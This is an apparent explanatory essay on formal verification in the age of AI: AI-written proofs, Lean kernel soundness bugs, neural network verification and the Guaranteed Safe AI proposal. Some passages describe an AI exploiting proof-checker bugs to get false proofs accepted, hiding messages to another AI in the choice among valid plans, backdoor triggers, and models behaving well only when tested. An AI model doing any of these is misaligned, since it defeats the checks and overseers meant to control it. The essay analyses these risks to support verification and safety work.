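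The harness for this library opens the stream, reads once and closes it. The two versions do the same thing at position 0, so the theorem that the harness never crashes is true and provable. This verification is brittle in the way the expert systems were, but a person who sees the label "verified" on the library may still conclude that it is safe to use.

Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that turn their input into any sequence of calls a well-behaved program might make. The harnesses can't allow every order of calls, because a program that reads from a closed stream crashes through its own fault, not the library's. The researchers use AI agents to work out which orders are legal from the code and its documentation, and they write the rules in temporal logic, for which Amir Pnueli won the Turing Award. They have released such harnesses for 29 libraries as a challenge to others. Proofs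 about these harnesses are harder because they must cover sequences of any length. An agent that misreads the documentation will also produce the wrong rules.

Even a proof that covers every legal use of a library may not guard against the attack that happens. Unlike the tests above, *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) starts from hand-chosen functions. It presents 22 proofs, built by AI agents, about part of the compression library liblzma. In 2024, an attacker hid a backdoor in this library by tampering with how its developers built and released it. The attack didn't depend on a memory error, so a proof of memory safety would not have prevented it. Such proofs are still well worth having, because memory errors are the largest class of exploited flaws in C and C++ code, around 70%.

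### Signal

On November 10, 2026, Google DeepMind announced proofs about Signal, the encrypted messaging app. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, report that agents in a system called AlphaProof Code verified Signal's core cryptographic protections down to machine instructions. This goes further than showing that a program doesn't crash, because a messaging app can run without crashing and still send its users' secrets to the wrong person.

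The proof is over three million lines of Lean according to DeepMind's announcement, and about twice that according to news reports. *AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026) reports that the work took four weeks. Human experts decided what to prove, the agents wrote the proofs, and people had to review only about 1% of the code. If the code includes the proofs, 1% is still tens of thousands of lines.

DeepMind also tested whether the method could recognise insecure code. It took two bugs that Signal's developers had fixed and put them back into a copy of the program. In both cases, the system produced a machine-checked proof that the copy was insecure. This is evidence that the specification excludes some real mistakes, although two known bugs are a small sample.

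Here too, the proof covers less than the name suggests. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the proof applies to a harness for two-person conversations, not to all of Signal's library. No proof about the code can protect a user whose phone an attacker has unlocked.

### Bugs in the proof checker

As with VIPER's million-step proof, people who rely on these proofs have to trust the program that checked them. In July 2026, two bugs in Lean's proof-checking kernel showed that such a program can itself be faulty.

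Both bugs made the kernel unsound. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so a checker that accepts a proof of one contradiction can be made to accept anything, including the claim that a faulty program is secure.

Patrick Hulin found one of these bugs with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's July 22, 2026 release notes for the repair, the bug could mislead only a kernel running in the same process as a malicious program. Such programs already had simpler ways to cheat. Users who suspect dishonesty are supposed to use a tool called comparator, which the bug did not affect.

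The other was more serious. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published what looked like a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance. The conjecture is that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. The disproof had no missing steps, and Lean accepted it, but it was worthless because it relied on a soundness bug in Lean's kernel. According to the developers' account, quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on July 28, and the developers had a repair an hour later.

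The mistake was in how the kernel handled certain data types whose definitions refer to themselves, as a tree consists of smaller trees. Some of these types have a parameter that their data never uses, and the kernel did not check that parameter properly. According to the notes on the repair (Lean, 2026), this bug worked even against comparator. An independent checker called nanoda did not have the bug, but Kumar showed that a single proof could get past both the kernel and nanoda by also exploiting an unrelated bug in nanoda, which has since been repaired.

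An honest mathematician would be very unlikely to stumble on such a bug. But an AI system trained to get its proofs accepted could learn to exploit one, because a flaw in the checker may be easier to find than a real proof. The practical defence is to use several checkers written by different people, so that a false proof would have to exploit a separate bug in each. The Lean project describes other kernel bugs that comparator alone would miss and that nanoda can catch.

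Much of the software outside the kernel can also go wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a tiny bogus proof that Lean displayed as correct because of a fault in a function that cuts up text. kirancodes.me (2026) describes a fault in Lean's runtime, the unverified C code that supports programs written in Lean. Fuzzing a verified compression program written by AI exposed it. A 156-byte ZIP file could list its contents as 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes long. The runtime added 24 bytes for its own records, the total wrapped around to 23, and the runtime set aside only 23 bytes. This is the same kind of mistake as in the program that removes a minus sign, and it was in the runtime beneath the code that the proof covered.

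All these faults could be fixed, and each fix benefits everyone who uses Lean. But one undetected bug could undermine thousands of proofs at once.

### Checking the statement

Even a perfect proof checker can't determine whether a theorem is the one its users wanted. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, discusses this problem on his blog, Xena. The post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) lists questions to ask before believing that Lean has confirmed a result, especially if AI wrote the code.

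The first is whether the formal statement matches the informal one. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance:

    for all natural numbers a, b, c, n:
        if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean, the natural numbers include 0. When a, b and c are all 0, both sides are equal, so the statement is false. This error is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement with a sound checker. The opposite error is worse. If a specification begins with a condition that is never met, such as the input having fewer than zero bytes, every program satisfies it and the proof is trivial.

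A statement can also be very long once it includes its definitions. In 2026, the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the largest theorems in mathematics. A reader needs about 5,600 lines of definitions to understand what it proved. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. He thinks the best evidence that they are right is that the proof succeeded.

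The second question is whether the code compiles, which can be surprisingly hard to check. In 2026, Claude wrote a complete 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. When Buzzard tried to compile it, his computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores. The proof did pass the test that the false version would have failed, as Anthropic used a comparator to confirm that its statement was the same as the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts check.

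Buzzard also looked at the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Of the 290 that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw the code next to the paper might well have assumed so. One paper proves a conjecture from 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary.

Program verification has the same problem, but without a library like Mathlib to help. Mathematicians have agreed for centuries on what Fermat's Last Theorem states, but there is no standard statement of what a photo-sharing program should do.

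### Which explanations of the decline this answers

The clearest change is in slow inference, the fourth explanation for the decline of logic-based AI. Lighthill thought that no general method could cope with the number of possible proofs. Language models have now made it practical to search for proofs about programs on hundreds of tests at once. The worst cases remain, but the models find proofs in many of the cases people care about.

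These proofs also weaken the sixth explanation, that learning overtakes structure built by hand. Learning did overtake people at writing proofs, but its output is now logic, which a checker built by hand accepts or rejects. Neither side in the old dispute expected this combination. The proofs don't show that anyone can verify a learned system, since most of the code in these projects was ordinary software.

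The first explanation, that hand-written knowledge doesn't scale, still applies in part. Claude wrote six times as many lines of proof in one project as Cyc has assertions. But a machine can check whether a line of proof follows from the lines before it, whereas someone had to know whether each of Cyc's assertions was true. Language models have therefore solved the problem of scale for proving what follows from a formal model, but much less of it for writing a correct model. The library project avoided this difficulty by using tests that developers had already written, so it has the same gaps as those tests.

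The third explanation was the difficulty of listing what an action changes and what it doesn't. Separation logic and the precise definition of a processor's instructions had largely solved this problem for software before language models arrived. Brittleness, the second explanation, remains a problem at the limits of every specification, as the program that reads twice shows.

The fifth explanation, that a proof concerns a model and not the world, still applies, although it matters much less for software than for most things. A verifier can work on the exact instructions the processor will carry out, and engineers can test the description of the processor on millions of examples. A hospital or a chemical plant has no equivalent set of instructions from which to build a world model. If the world model omits a valve, a language model could write a flawless, million-line proof that a tank never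 overflows, and the real tank could still overflow.

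## ACAS Xu: verifying a neural network directly

A neural network's behaviour comes from thousands or billions of numbers set by training, not from source code that an engineer can reason about line by line, and a person can learn almost nothing by reading them. But a network is still a formula, so a solver can in principle prove things about it. Such proofs are difficult because inference gets harder as a formal language becomes more expressive, a problem that researchers in logic-based AI knew well.

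In 1984, Ronald Brachman and Hector Levesque gave a clear example of the trade-off between how much a language can express and how quickly a program can reason with it. They compared two small languages for describing classes of people and things. The smaller one can express "a person whose children are all doctors", and a program can always decide quickly whether one description is a special case of another. The larger one adds a single construction, which allows "a person whose daughters are all doctors". This makes the same decision at least as hard as SAT, and no known method is fast in every case. Cyc's designers dealt with this trade-off by adding special-purpose reasoners, and people who verify neural networks have done something similar.

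### Forty-five small networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its designers computed the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table of more than two gigabytes, too large for many aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to imitate the table in less than three megabytes. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues set out to prove properties of an early prototype of these networks.

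There are 45 of them, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values for the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Each has 300 neurons in six layers and takes five inputs:

- ρ, the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder, in feet
- θ, the direction of the intruder, in radians from straight ahead
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the drone's own
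- v_own and v_int, the two speeds in feet per second

The outputs are scores for five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system gives the advisory with the lowest score.

Engineers had tested ACAS Xu in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but the inputs vary continuously, so a bad case could lie between any two tests. Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties that should hold for every input in some region. The third is that if the intruder is directly ahead and coming towards the drone, the network never advises "clear of conflict":

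    if    1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800
    and   −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06
    and   ψ ≥ 3.10
    and   v_own ≥ 980  and  v_int ≥ 960
    then  some other advisory scores lower than "clear of conflict"

As with the 32-bit program, a solver then searches for an input that breaks the property.

### Why the problem is hard

Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, x, and passes it through a function called a ReLU, which returns max(0, x). A neuron is therefore either active, and passes x on unchanged, or inactive, and returns 0. If it is already settled which neurons are active, the problem reduces to a set of linear inequalities, which the simplex method, a standard algorithm from the 1940s, can usually handle quickly. Otherwise, a solver may have to try every combination of active and inactive neurons. For 300 neurons there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros.

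Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which puts it in the same class as SAT. Their proof turns any SAT formula into a network. For a clause such as "a or b or c", where 1 stands for true and 0 for false, one ReLU is enough:

    y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c))

y is 0 if all three inputs are 0, and 1 if any of them is 1. A network that adds up the y's for a formula of 50 clauses can output 50 only if some assignment makes the whole formula true. (A few extra ReLUs keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.) So a verifier that was fast on every network would also be fast on every SAT formula. As in Brachman and Levesque's example, linear inequalities are easy, but adding one construction makes them hard.

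Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, puts off splitting a neuron into its two cases. It lets the neuron's input and output be inconsistent for a while, repairs them, and splits only after it has repaired the same neuron five times. Splitting about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to determine the state of the rest. Two well-known general-purpose solvers answered none of eight simple test questions within four hours per question, while Reluplex answered each in at most 93 seconds.

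The real properties took longer to check. Reluplex proved the property about the oncoming intruder for all 42 networks it applies to in just under eight hours. Another took 110 hours for 41 networks, and the check timed out on four more. Reluplex also found an input for which one network's output did not match the original table, a fault that the developers planned to remove by retraining.

One failure was a mistake in the specification. The second property required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower than the drone. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 of 36 networks, and the researchers then decided the networks were behaving acceptably. The networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, which was left out of the property.

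### Bound propagation with two neurons

Most verifiers now begin with a cheaper method called bound propagation. Take a network with one input x, two neurons and one output y:

    a = x        b = −x
    y = max(0, a) + max(0, b)

Like the short program that illustrated verification earlier, it computes the size of a number without its sign. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1 and an engineer wants to prove that y is never more than 1.5. She can push the range of x through the network one step at a time:

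    a is in [−1, 1]           b is in [−1, 1]
    max(0, a) is in [0, 1]    max(0, b) is in [0, 1]
    y is in [0, 2]

This calculation is quick, but it doesn't prove what she wants. The true maximum is 1. The calculation treated it as possible for both neurons to output 1 at once, but a is 1 only when x is 1, and b is 1 only when x is −1. Because the calculated range is an overapproximation, the failed proof doesn't mean that the network violates the property.

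She can split the problem at x = 0. If x is zero or more, b is inactive, and if x is zero or less, a is inactive, so this one split determines whether each neuron is active. In both cases y is between 0 and 1, which proves the property.

She can also keep track of how the neurons depend on x. Between −1 and 1, max(0, a) never rises above the straight line (a + 1)/2, and the same is true of b. So

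    y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

The x cancels, and she gets the exact answer without splitting anything. Lines take more work than plain ranges, and more complex shapes take still more. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) recommends one family of shapes, zonotopes, as a good trade-off between efficiency and expressivity, the same trade-off Brachman and Levesque described in a different setting. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that such methods can make "stupid mistakes" through severe overapproximation, but says they work well in practice.

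### The state of the art in 2026

Researchers test their verifiers against one another every year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that three tools answered all 186 ACAS Xu questions, each within the 116-second limit. In 2017, some of these questions had taken days. The best tools combine linear bounds with splitting and run many cases at once on graphics processors. Anthropic's Claude Code wrote the runner-up, Vibecheck, over two months.

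These are some of the networks in the competition:

| Network | Parameters | What the verifier has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence's rephrasings gets the right label |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advisories satisfy the ten properties |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changing each colour value by up to 1/255 doesn't change the label |
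| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Changing anything from one pixel to the whole image slightly doesn't change the label |

Other properties concern power grids, aircraft maintenance and databases. One requires that a larger input never leads to a smaller output. The winning tool settled 94% of the questions in the main track, but only 63% of a set chosen to be difficult.

Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are especially hard to verify because they multiply quantities that all depend on the input. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presented the first algorithm for verifying them and applied it to models that classify text as positive or negative. The two transformers in the 2026 competition have only two or three layers each and label about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

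Verifying language models is much further off. The largest downloadable ones have around a trillion parameters, several thousand times as many as VGG-16. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) found that verifiers could not yet handle even all of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, so they checked it one layer at a time. Researchers often interpret a language model by training simpler networks, whose neurons have readable labels, to imitate its layers. Ladner and Althoff proved limits on how much such an imitation can differ from the real layer when someone replaces words with synonyms.

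To cover the whole model, they would have to prove that everything one block of layers can output lies inside the region already checked for the next block. At layer 6, the checked region was about five times too small. They expect better training and more computing power to narrow the gap. But replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-word prediction in 21% of cases, and no verifier, however fast, can prove a model robust to changes that alter its predictions.

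### No formula for a pedestrian

Faster solvers also can't supply a specification. ACAS Xu was easy to specify because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so Katz and colleagues could write "directly ahead" as a range for θ. Nobody can write a formula over pixel values that is true of exactly the images that contain a pedestrian, and with such a formula there would be little need to train a network to find pedestrians.

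Researchers usually prove robustness instead, meaning that the network gives the same label to every image close enough to a given one. This is useful against small disturbances, but a network that mistakes a certain pedestrian for a lamp post can provably make the same mistake on every nearby image. The range of images covered can also be very small. In one of the competition's benchmarks, a robot's camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre.

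Harmful advice is even harder to define. The sentence classifiers in the table come from a benchmark on two problems: chatbots that give harmful medical advice, and chatbots that fail to admit they are machines when asked. Its designers generated rephrasings of each relevant sentence, some of them with a language model, and used another model to turn each rephrasing into a list of 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box around those lists and used verifiers to try to prove that a small classifier gives the right label everywhere inside it. The formula contains no definition of harm, only a box around some examples, and it doesn't cover rephrasings that fall outside the box.

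Another benchmark gets around the problem with a learned generator, which draws a road scene from a chosen distance to the car in front and four numbers that control the surroundings. The verifier then has to prove that a second network, which estimates the distance from the picture, gives an answer close to the chosen distance. This specification is about distance, which is what an engineer cares about. But the trusted base now includes the generator, and real roads contain things that it never draws.

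### Proofs over real numbers

Most verifiers treat a network as a function of real numbers, but computers round the results of arithmetic. Suppose a neuron adds 10¹⁶, 1 and −10¹⁶. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, adding from left to right gives 0, because the 1 is too small to change the first number. Adding the two large numbers first gives 1. The order of addition may therefore determine whether the neuron is active on a given input.

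These differences are usually tiny, but an attacker can look for places where they matter. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found counterexamples to robustness results from a verifier that is exact in theory. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes networks whose hidden behaviour depends on the order in which numbers are added, which can vary between machines. Using exact arithmetic for the proof doesn't help, because the network will still run with rounding.

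Under the competition's rules, a counterexample counts in full only if the network, run on one fixed version of the software, breaks the property. If the counterexample misses by less than 0.0001, the tool that found it still gets its points, but so does a rival that claims to have proved the property. The organisers would eventually like every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

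This gap can be closed in principle, unlike the lack of a formula for a pedestrian. Jia and Rinard recommend that verifiers model rounding either exactly or conservatively. A conservative verifier adds a margin for the largest possible rounding error, which can be wide enough to cover any order of addition. A network whose hidden behaviour relies on rounding should then fail the proof.

Exact modelling is much slower. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested eight general software verifiers on 912 tasks. One, ESBMC, made no mistakes in its basic setting but settled only 162 tasks. Another, CBMC, settled 371 correctly and got 121 wrong.

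### Certificates that are hard to find and easier to check

Many questions about a controller concern what happens over unlimited time, such as whether a drone always returns to level flight. Nobody can check infinitely many steps one by one, so engineers have long used a certificate called a Lyapunov function. It gives each state a number that is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step.

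The two-neuron network can serve as one. Let x be a drone's height error, and suppose that its controller always overcorrects by half, so that an error of x becomes −x/2 after one step. The network's output V is the size of the error:

    V(now)  = |x|
    V(next) = |−x/2| = |x|/2

V halves at every step, so the error shrinks towards zero for ever. The proof examined only one step.

A suitable V is hard to find for realistic systems, so researchers train a neural network to serve as one. They don't have to trust the training, because a sound check will reject a bad certificate. Claude's proofs about software libraries also come from an untrusted model and are checked separately. *Neural Model Checking* (2024), which uses learned certificates for hardware designs, observes that checking a certificate is much simpler than solving the original problem. In the 2026 competition, three verifiers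 settled all 12 questions about learned safety certificates for control systems, finding six certificates valid and six invalid.

When chance affects the system, as gusts of wind affect a drone, V may sometimes rise but must fall on average. Such functions are called supermartingales. A gambler who starts with one dollar, can't go into debt and never gets favourable odds has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding 20 dollars. Similarly, if V is never negative, starts at 1 or less, never rises on average and is at least 20 in every dangerous state, the chance of ever reaching danger is at most 5%. In *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022) trained certificates that also show the system reaching its goal, and tested them on three control tasks. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal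 Guarantees* (2023) joins several such tasks. If two stages in a row each succeed at least 95% of the time, the whole succeeds at least 90% of the time.

Even these easier checks can be difficult. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026), checking that V falls at every step took less than a second for a pendulum, but five to ten hours on a graphics processor for a robot arm. Most methods for a related kind of certificate also assume that the engineer knows exactly how the system moves, according to *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026). Language models may help find certificates, and *LLM2Cert* (2026) has them write certificates for a solver or Lean to check.

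### The network in its loop

People want ACAS Xu to keep aircraft from colliding, but Katz and colleagues' properties cover only the networks. A certificate covers both the controller and the system it controls.

The property about the oncoming intruder shows this difference. At those speeds the two aircraft close at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second if they are at the same height. A strong turn, at three degrees per second, would move the drone only about 20 feet sideways in that time. The advice to turn is correct, but by then it is nearly useless. The drone's safety depends on what the networks advised many seconds earlier and on how the aircraft moved in between.

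*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) therefore included aircraft movement in the proof and verified two simplified systems modelled on early versions of ACAS. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) noted that there was still no proof that a collision was impossible with the ACAS Xu networks.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, divided the possible encounters into small cells. They started from the cells in which the aircraft have collided and worked backwards, finding at each step which cells could lead there. If this search never reaches a cell where an encounter can begin, the system is safe. When it did reach one, they made the cells smaller, in case the cells had been too coarse to give an accurate result. They eventually found encounters in which the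 real networks steer the drone into a collision. Researchers had by then spent five years proving properties of these networks, mostly without accounting for the movement of the aircraft.

Bak and Tran could do this because a few equations describe how an aircraft flies, but there are no such equations for what a person does after reading a chatbot's advice. Some Guaranteed Safe AI proposals check each of the network's outputs instead of analysing the network itself, but the checker still needs a model of what each output would lead to.

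## Guaranteed Safe AI: the proposal and how it differs from logic-based AI

*Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) proposed that robots perform each action only if they could prove it permissible under an ethical code that people had selected. Guaranteed Safe AI also requires a proof, but the machine that proposes the action no longer has to reason in logic.

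### Robots that need a proof before they act

The method relies on deontic logic, which adds symbols for obligation to ordinary logic. People write down the ethical code, some general truths about things like time and events, and the facts of the robot's workplace, such as a hospital's floor plan. The robot needs a proof that an action is permissible before performing it. If the logic doesn't settle whether an action is permissible, the robot stops and people decide.

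The worked example takes place in an intensive care unit in 2020. One robot cares for a patient on life support, and could end the life support to obtain organs for five other people. A second robot cares for a patient in severe pain, and could delay an expensive painkiller to save the hospital money. Bringsjord and colleagues compare four ethical codes, of which only this one works:

    Code:        robot 1 ought not to end the life support
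                 robot 2 ought not to delay the painkiller
    Assumption:  each robot does what it ought to do
    Conclusion:  the life support continues and the painkiller
                 arrives on time

Another code has only the painkiller rule. It doesn't specify what robot 1 does, so the good outcome doesn't follow from the code, and the hospital can find this out before switching the robots on.

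Bringsjord and colleagues preferred proof to testing because a robot can pass every trial and still fail the next day. They expected a given workplace to need no more than about four million formulas, which they thought theorem provers could handle quickly enough. But their conclusion depends on assuming that the robots do what they ought to do. That assumption is reasonable for a robot that can act only on a prover's output, but not for a learned system.

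They also admitted that their logic had trouble with people who break the rules. Suppose a surgeon ought to operate, and if he is going to operate, he ought to tell the patient so. If he isn't going to operate, he ought not to tell the patient that he will, and he doesn't operate. The standard logic of obligation then implies both that he ought to tell the patient and that he ought not to. Anything can be proved from a contradiction, so a robot using this logic could prove any action permissible once a surgeon failed to operate when he should have.

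Briggs, in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, points out a different weakness using a robot whose only rule is not to knock down a tower of soda cans that doesn't belong to its operator. The robot refuses an order to knock down the red tower, which belongs to someone else. The operator then steers it until it faces the tower and orders it to go straight ahead. The robot obeys because nobody has told it that driving forward will destroy the tower. After its programmers fix this, the operator tells it that its sensor is broken and the red tower is really green.

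The robot applies its rule correctly every time, but it fails because it can't predict what its action will do or has false information about the tower. So the frame problem remains even if logic is used only to forbid actions, because the checker still has to predict their consequences.

### Proof-carrying code

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, wanted to put similar checks on everything that a dangerous AI might use, including drones, DNA synthesis machines and the chips that run AI. They built on proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis, which works like this:

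1. The owner of a computer publishes a specification, for example that a program must never read memory outside its own area.
2. Whoever writes a program sends it with a formal proof that it meets the specification.
3. The computer checks the proof, and runs the program only if the proof is valid.

The programmer does the hard work of finding the proof, and the owner only has to check it, so the owner doesn't have to trust the programmer. Checking is easy by comparison. Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, has a checker that is only 300 lines long. The same approach suits an untrusted AI, since even a superintelligent system can't prove something false. However, the bugs in Lean's kernel show that an AI might be able to get a false proof accepted by exploiting an error in the checker.

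Tegmark and Omohundro would extend the check from software to physical actions. A chip would not run programs that arrive without a proof, and a DNA synthesis machine would not start without one. People would keep control of the specifications, with AI helping them notice omissions, and AI would write the programs and proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro didn't expect the finished programs to be neural networks. In their view, networks are better than other software at learning but not at running what they have learned, so an AI could extract a network's knowledge and rewrite it as ordinary code.

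In 2023 this depended on provers that did not yet exist. Tegmark and Omohundro observed that around 2014 several fields of AI that used old-fashioned methods had been "ripe for transformation" by machine learning, and suspected that theorem proving had reached the same stage. They were right, and within about three years language models were writing proofs about whole software libraries. Rewriting networks as readable code is a separate problem, and the better-known proposal of 2024 doesn't depend on solving it.

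They also argued that proof is the only way to control a very capable AI. By the completeness theorem of first-order logic, a safety property that has no proof must fail in some case that the axioms allow, and a hostile AI may find that case. This reasoning is valid, but the axioms may allow cases that the real world doesn't, such as a tank whose level jumps to 500 litres while it drains. A property may also have a proof that is too long for anyone to find. Failing to find a proof is therefore a reason to worry, but it doesn't show that the system is unsafe.

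### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) named this family of proposals. Its seventeen authors include Tegmark, Omohundro, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and Clark Barrett, who had helped verify the ACAS Xu networks. According to *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with two of them, the paper grew out of the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where several researchers realised that their separate plans were converging.

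Their proposal has three parts, which they define roughly as follows:

    World model:    takes a state of the world and an action, and
                    returns a set of probability distributions
                    over what happens next
    Specification:  gives each policy a score from 0 to 1,
                    relative to the world model
    Verifier:       computes that score, or estimates it

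A policy is the rule an AI system uses to choose its actions. The system passes if its score, such as the probability that nobody gets hurt, lies in a range that society has decided to permit. The AI itself can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the verifier only has to show that the network, or each action it proposes, meets the specification.

For a self-driving car, the world model would describe the road, the weather, the other vehicles and the people nearby. The specification would be a set of traffic and safety rules, ranked by importance, with a smaller core of rules that still apply when the car encounters conditions the model doesn't cover.

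Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide:

| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, with all assumptions hidden in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Specification | 0: none | 3: handwritten rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise | 7: a complete account of everything people might want |
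| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 5: automated tests that also use the system's internal states | 10: a sound bound on the chance of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

These levels rank how much safety a method would give if it worked, not how likely it is to work. Nobody knows how to write a level 7 specification. Builders can also mix levels, for example by using a rigorous model of a car's sensors and a much looser one of its passengers.

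The word "guaranteed" covers several kinds of result. Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the paper, gives examples in a defence of the approach (Ammann, 2025, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*). A yes-or-no proof might show that two subsystems never run at the same time. A sound bound might show that the chance of a part exceeding 15°C is at most 1%. The weakest kind is a proof that an estimate of the risk would become correct if the computer ran for long enough. Such an estimate may still be badly wrong when someone uses it, because the computer hasn't yet found some way the system could fail. The official definition of Guaranteed Safe AI includes this kind, even though the same paper calls for level 8 or above for strong guarantees, which means knowing how much the verifier has left unchecked.

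An untrusted AI might also hide information in a plan that passes every check. If 1,024 factory schedules are equally good and equally safe, the AI's choice among them can carry ten bits, perhaps as part of a message to another AI. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the proposed solution is the only correct one. The AI could then choose only between giving that answer and declining to answer, which limits it to one bit. But most practical problems have many acceptable solutions, so someone would first have to write a specification that only one solution satisfies.

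### The case against relying on tests

AI companies mostly judge the safety of their models by testing them. Dalrymple and colleagues object that testers can easily miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day. A hostile developer could plant a hidden behaviour that is practically impossible to find without knowing its trigger. A capable model might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then.

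Test results can go out of date too. Suppose a self-driving car completes a million miles without an accident. Human drivers may later get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them, and then the old figures no longer apply. The test is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because a car with a true rate of one accident per million miles would still have about a 37% chance of completing it without an accident. The car would need about three million miles without an accident to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below one per million.

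Proponents of Guaranteed Safe AI like to compare it to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of engineering later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for having a theory, which lets an engineer predict how an untested bridge will behave, but a weaker one for formal proof, which bridge builders hardly use. They combine well-tested models with generous safety margins.

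A world model also needs testing, but the equipment it describes, such as a valve, won't behave differently because an engineer is measuring it, as an AI might. If the model is separate from the AI under control, and that AI neither wrote the model nor supplied the data, people can test the model without worrying that the AI is deceiving them.

### An interval of probabilities

A world model has to represent what its builders don't know. They can take a Bayesian approach, giving every possibility a probability and revising it as evidence comes in. But sometimes they have no good basis for any particular number, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. The world model can then contain a set of probabilities, and the verifier has to show that the specification holds for all of them.

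Suppose an AI system manages a town's electricity. Long records show that demand surges on 10% of days. A new backup generator has between a 1% and a 5% chance of being out of order on any given day, and nobody can be more precise. The town loses power if both happen on the same day. If they are independent, the risk per day is

    at least   0.10 × 0.01 = 0.1%
    at most    0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%

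Suppose the specification allows a risk of at most 0.4%. A Bayesian who considers every value from 1% to 5% equally likely would use the average, 3%, calculate a risk of 0.3%, and approve the plan. A verifier that uses the whole interval would reject it because the risk might be 0.5%. The verifier would approve a plan to pay factories to use less electricity if that plan's risk were known to be 0.35%, although the Bayesian would consider it slightly worse than the first plan.

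Surges and breakdowns are also assumed to be independent, but a heat wave could cause both. If the engineers know nothing about how the two are related, the risk could be anywhere from zero to 5%, because every breakdown might fall on a day of high demand. The upper limit is then ten times higher, and the verifier will reject any plan that relies on the generator until someone collects data on hot days.

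*Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an explanation of Dalrymple's earlier plan, recommends a theory called infra-Bayesianism for this kind of reasoning with sets of probabilities. It also envisions several competing world models instead of a single one, since scientists' theories often disagree. Dalrymple and colleagues would similarly have the world model list a range of things a person might do, because an accurate model of a person would be about as hard to understand as an advanced AI. The verifier would have to allow for every action on the list.

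### Short horizons, monitors and backup plans

A safety proof becomes less reliable as the period it covers gets longer. Suppose there is at most a 0.1% chance per step that the world model is wrong. A policy that is provably safe in the model for n steps is then safe in reality with probability at least 0.999ⁿ. This lower bound is about 99% for 10 steps, 90% for 100 and 37% for 1,000. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving an AI system for a limited period. If nobody has verified it again by the end of that period, it shuts down or switches to a safe mode.

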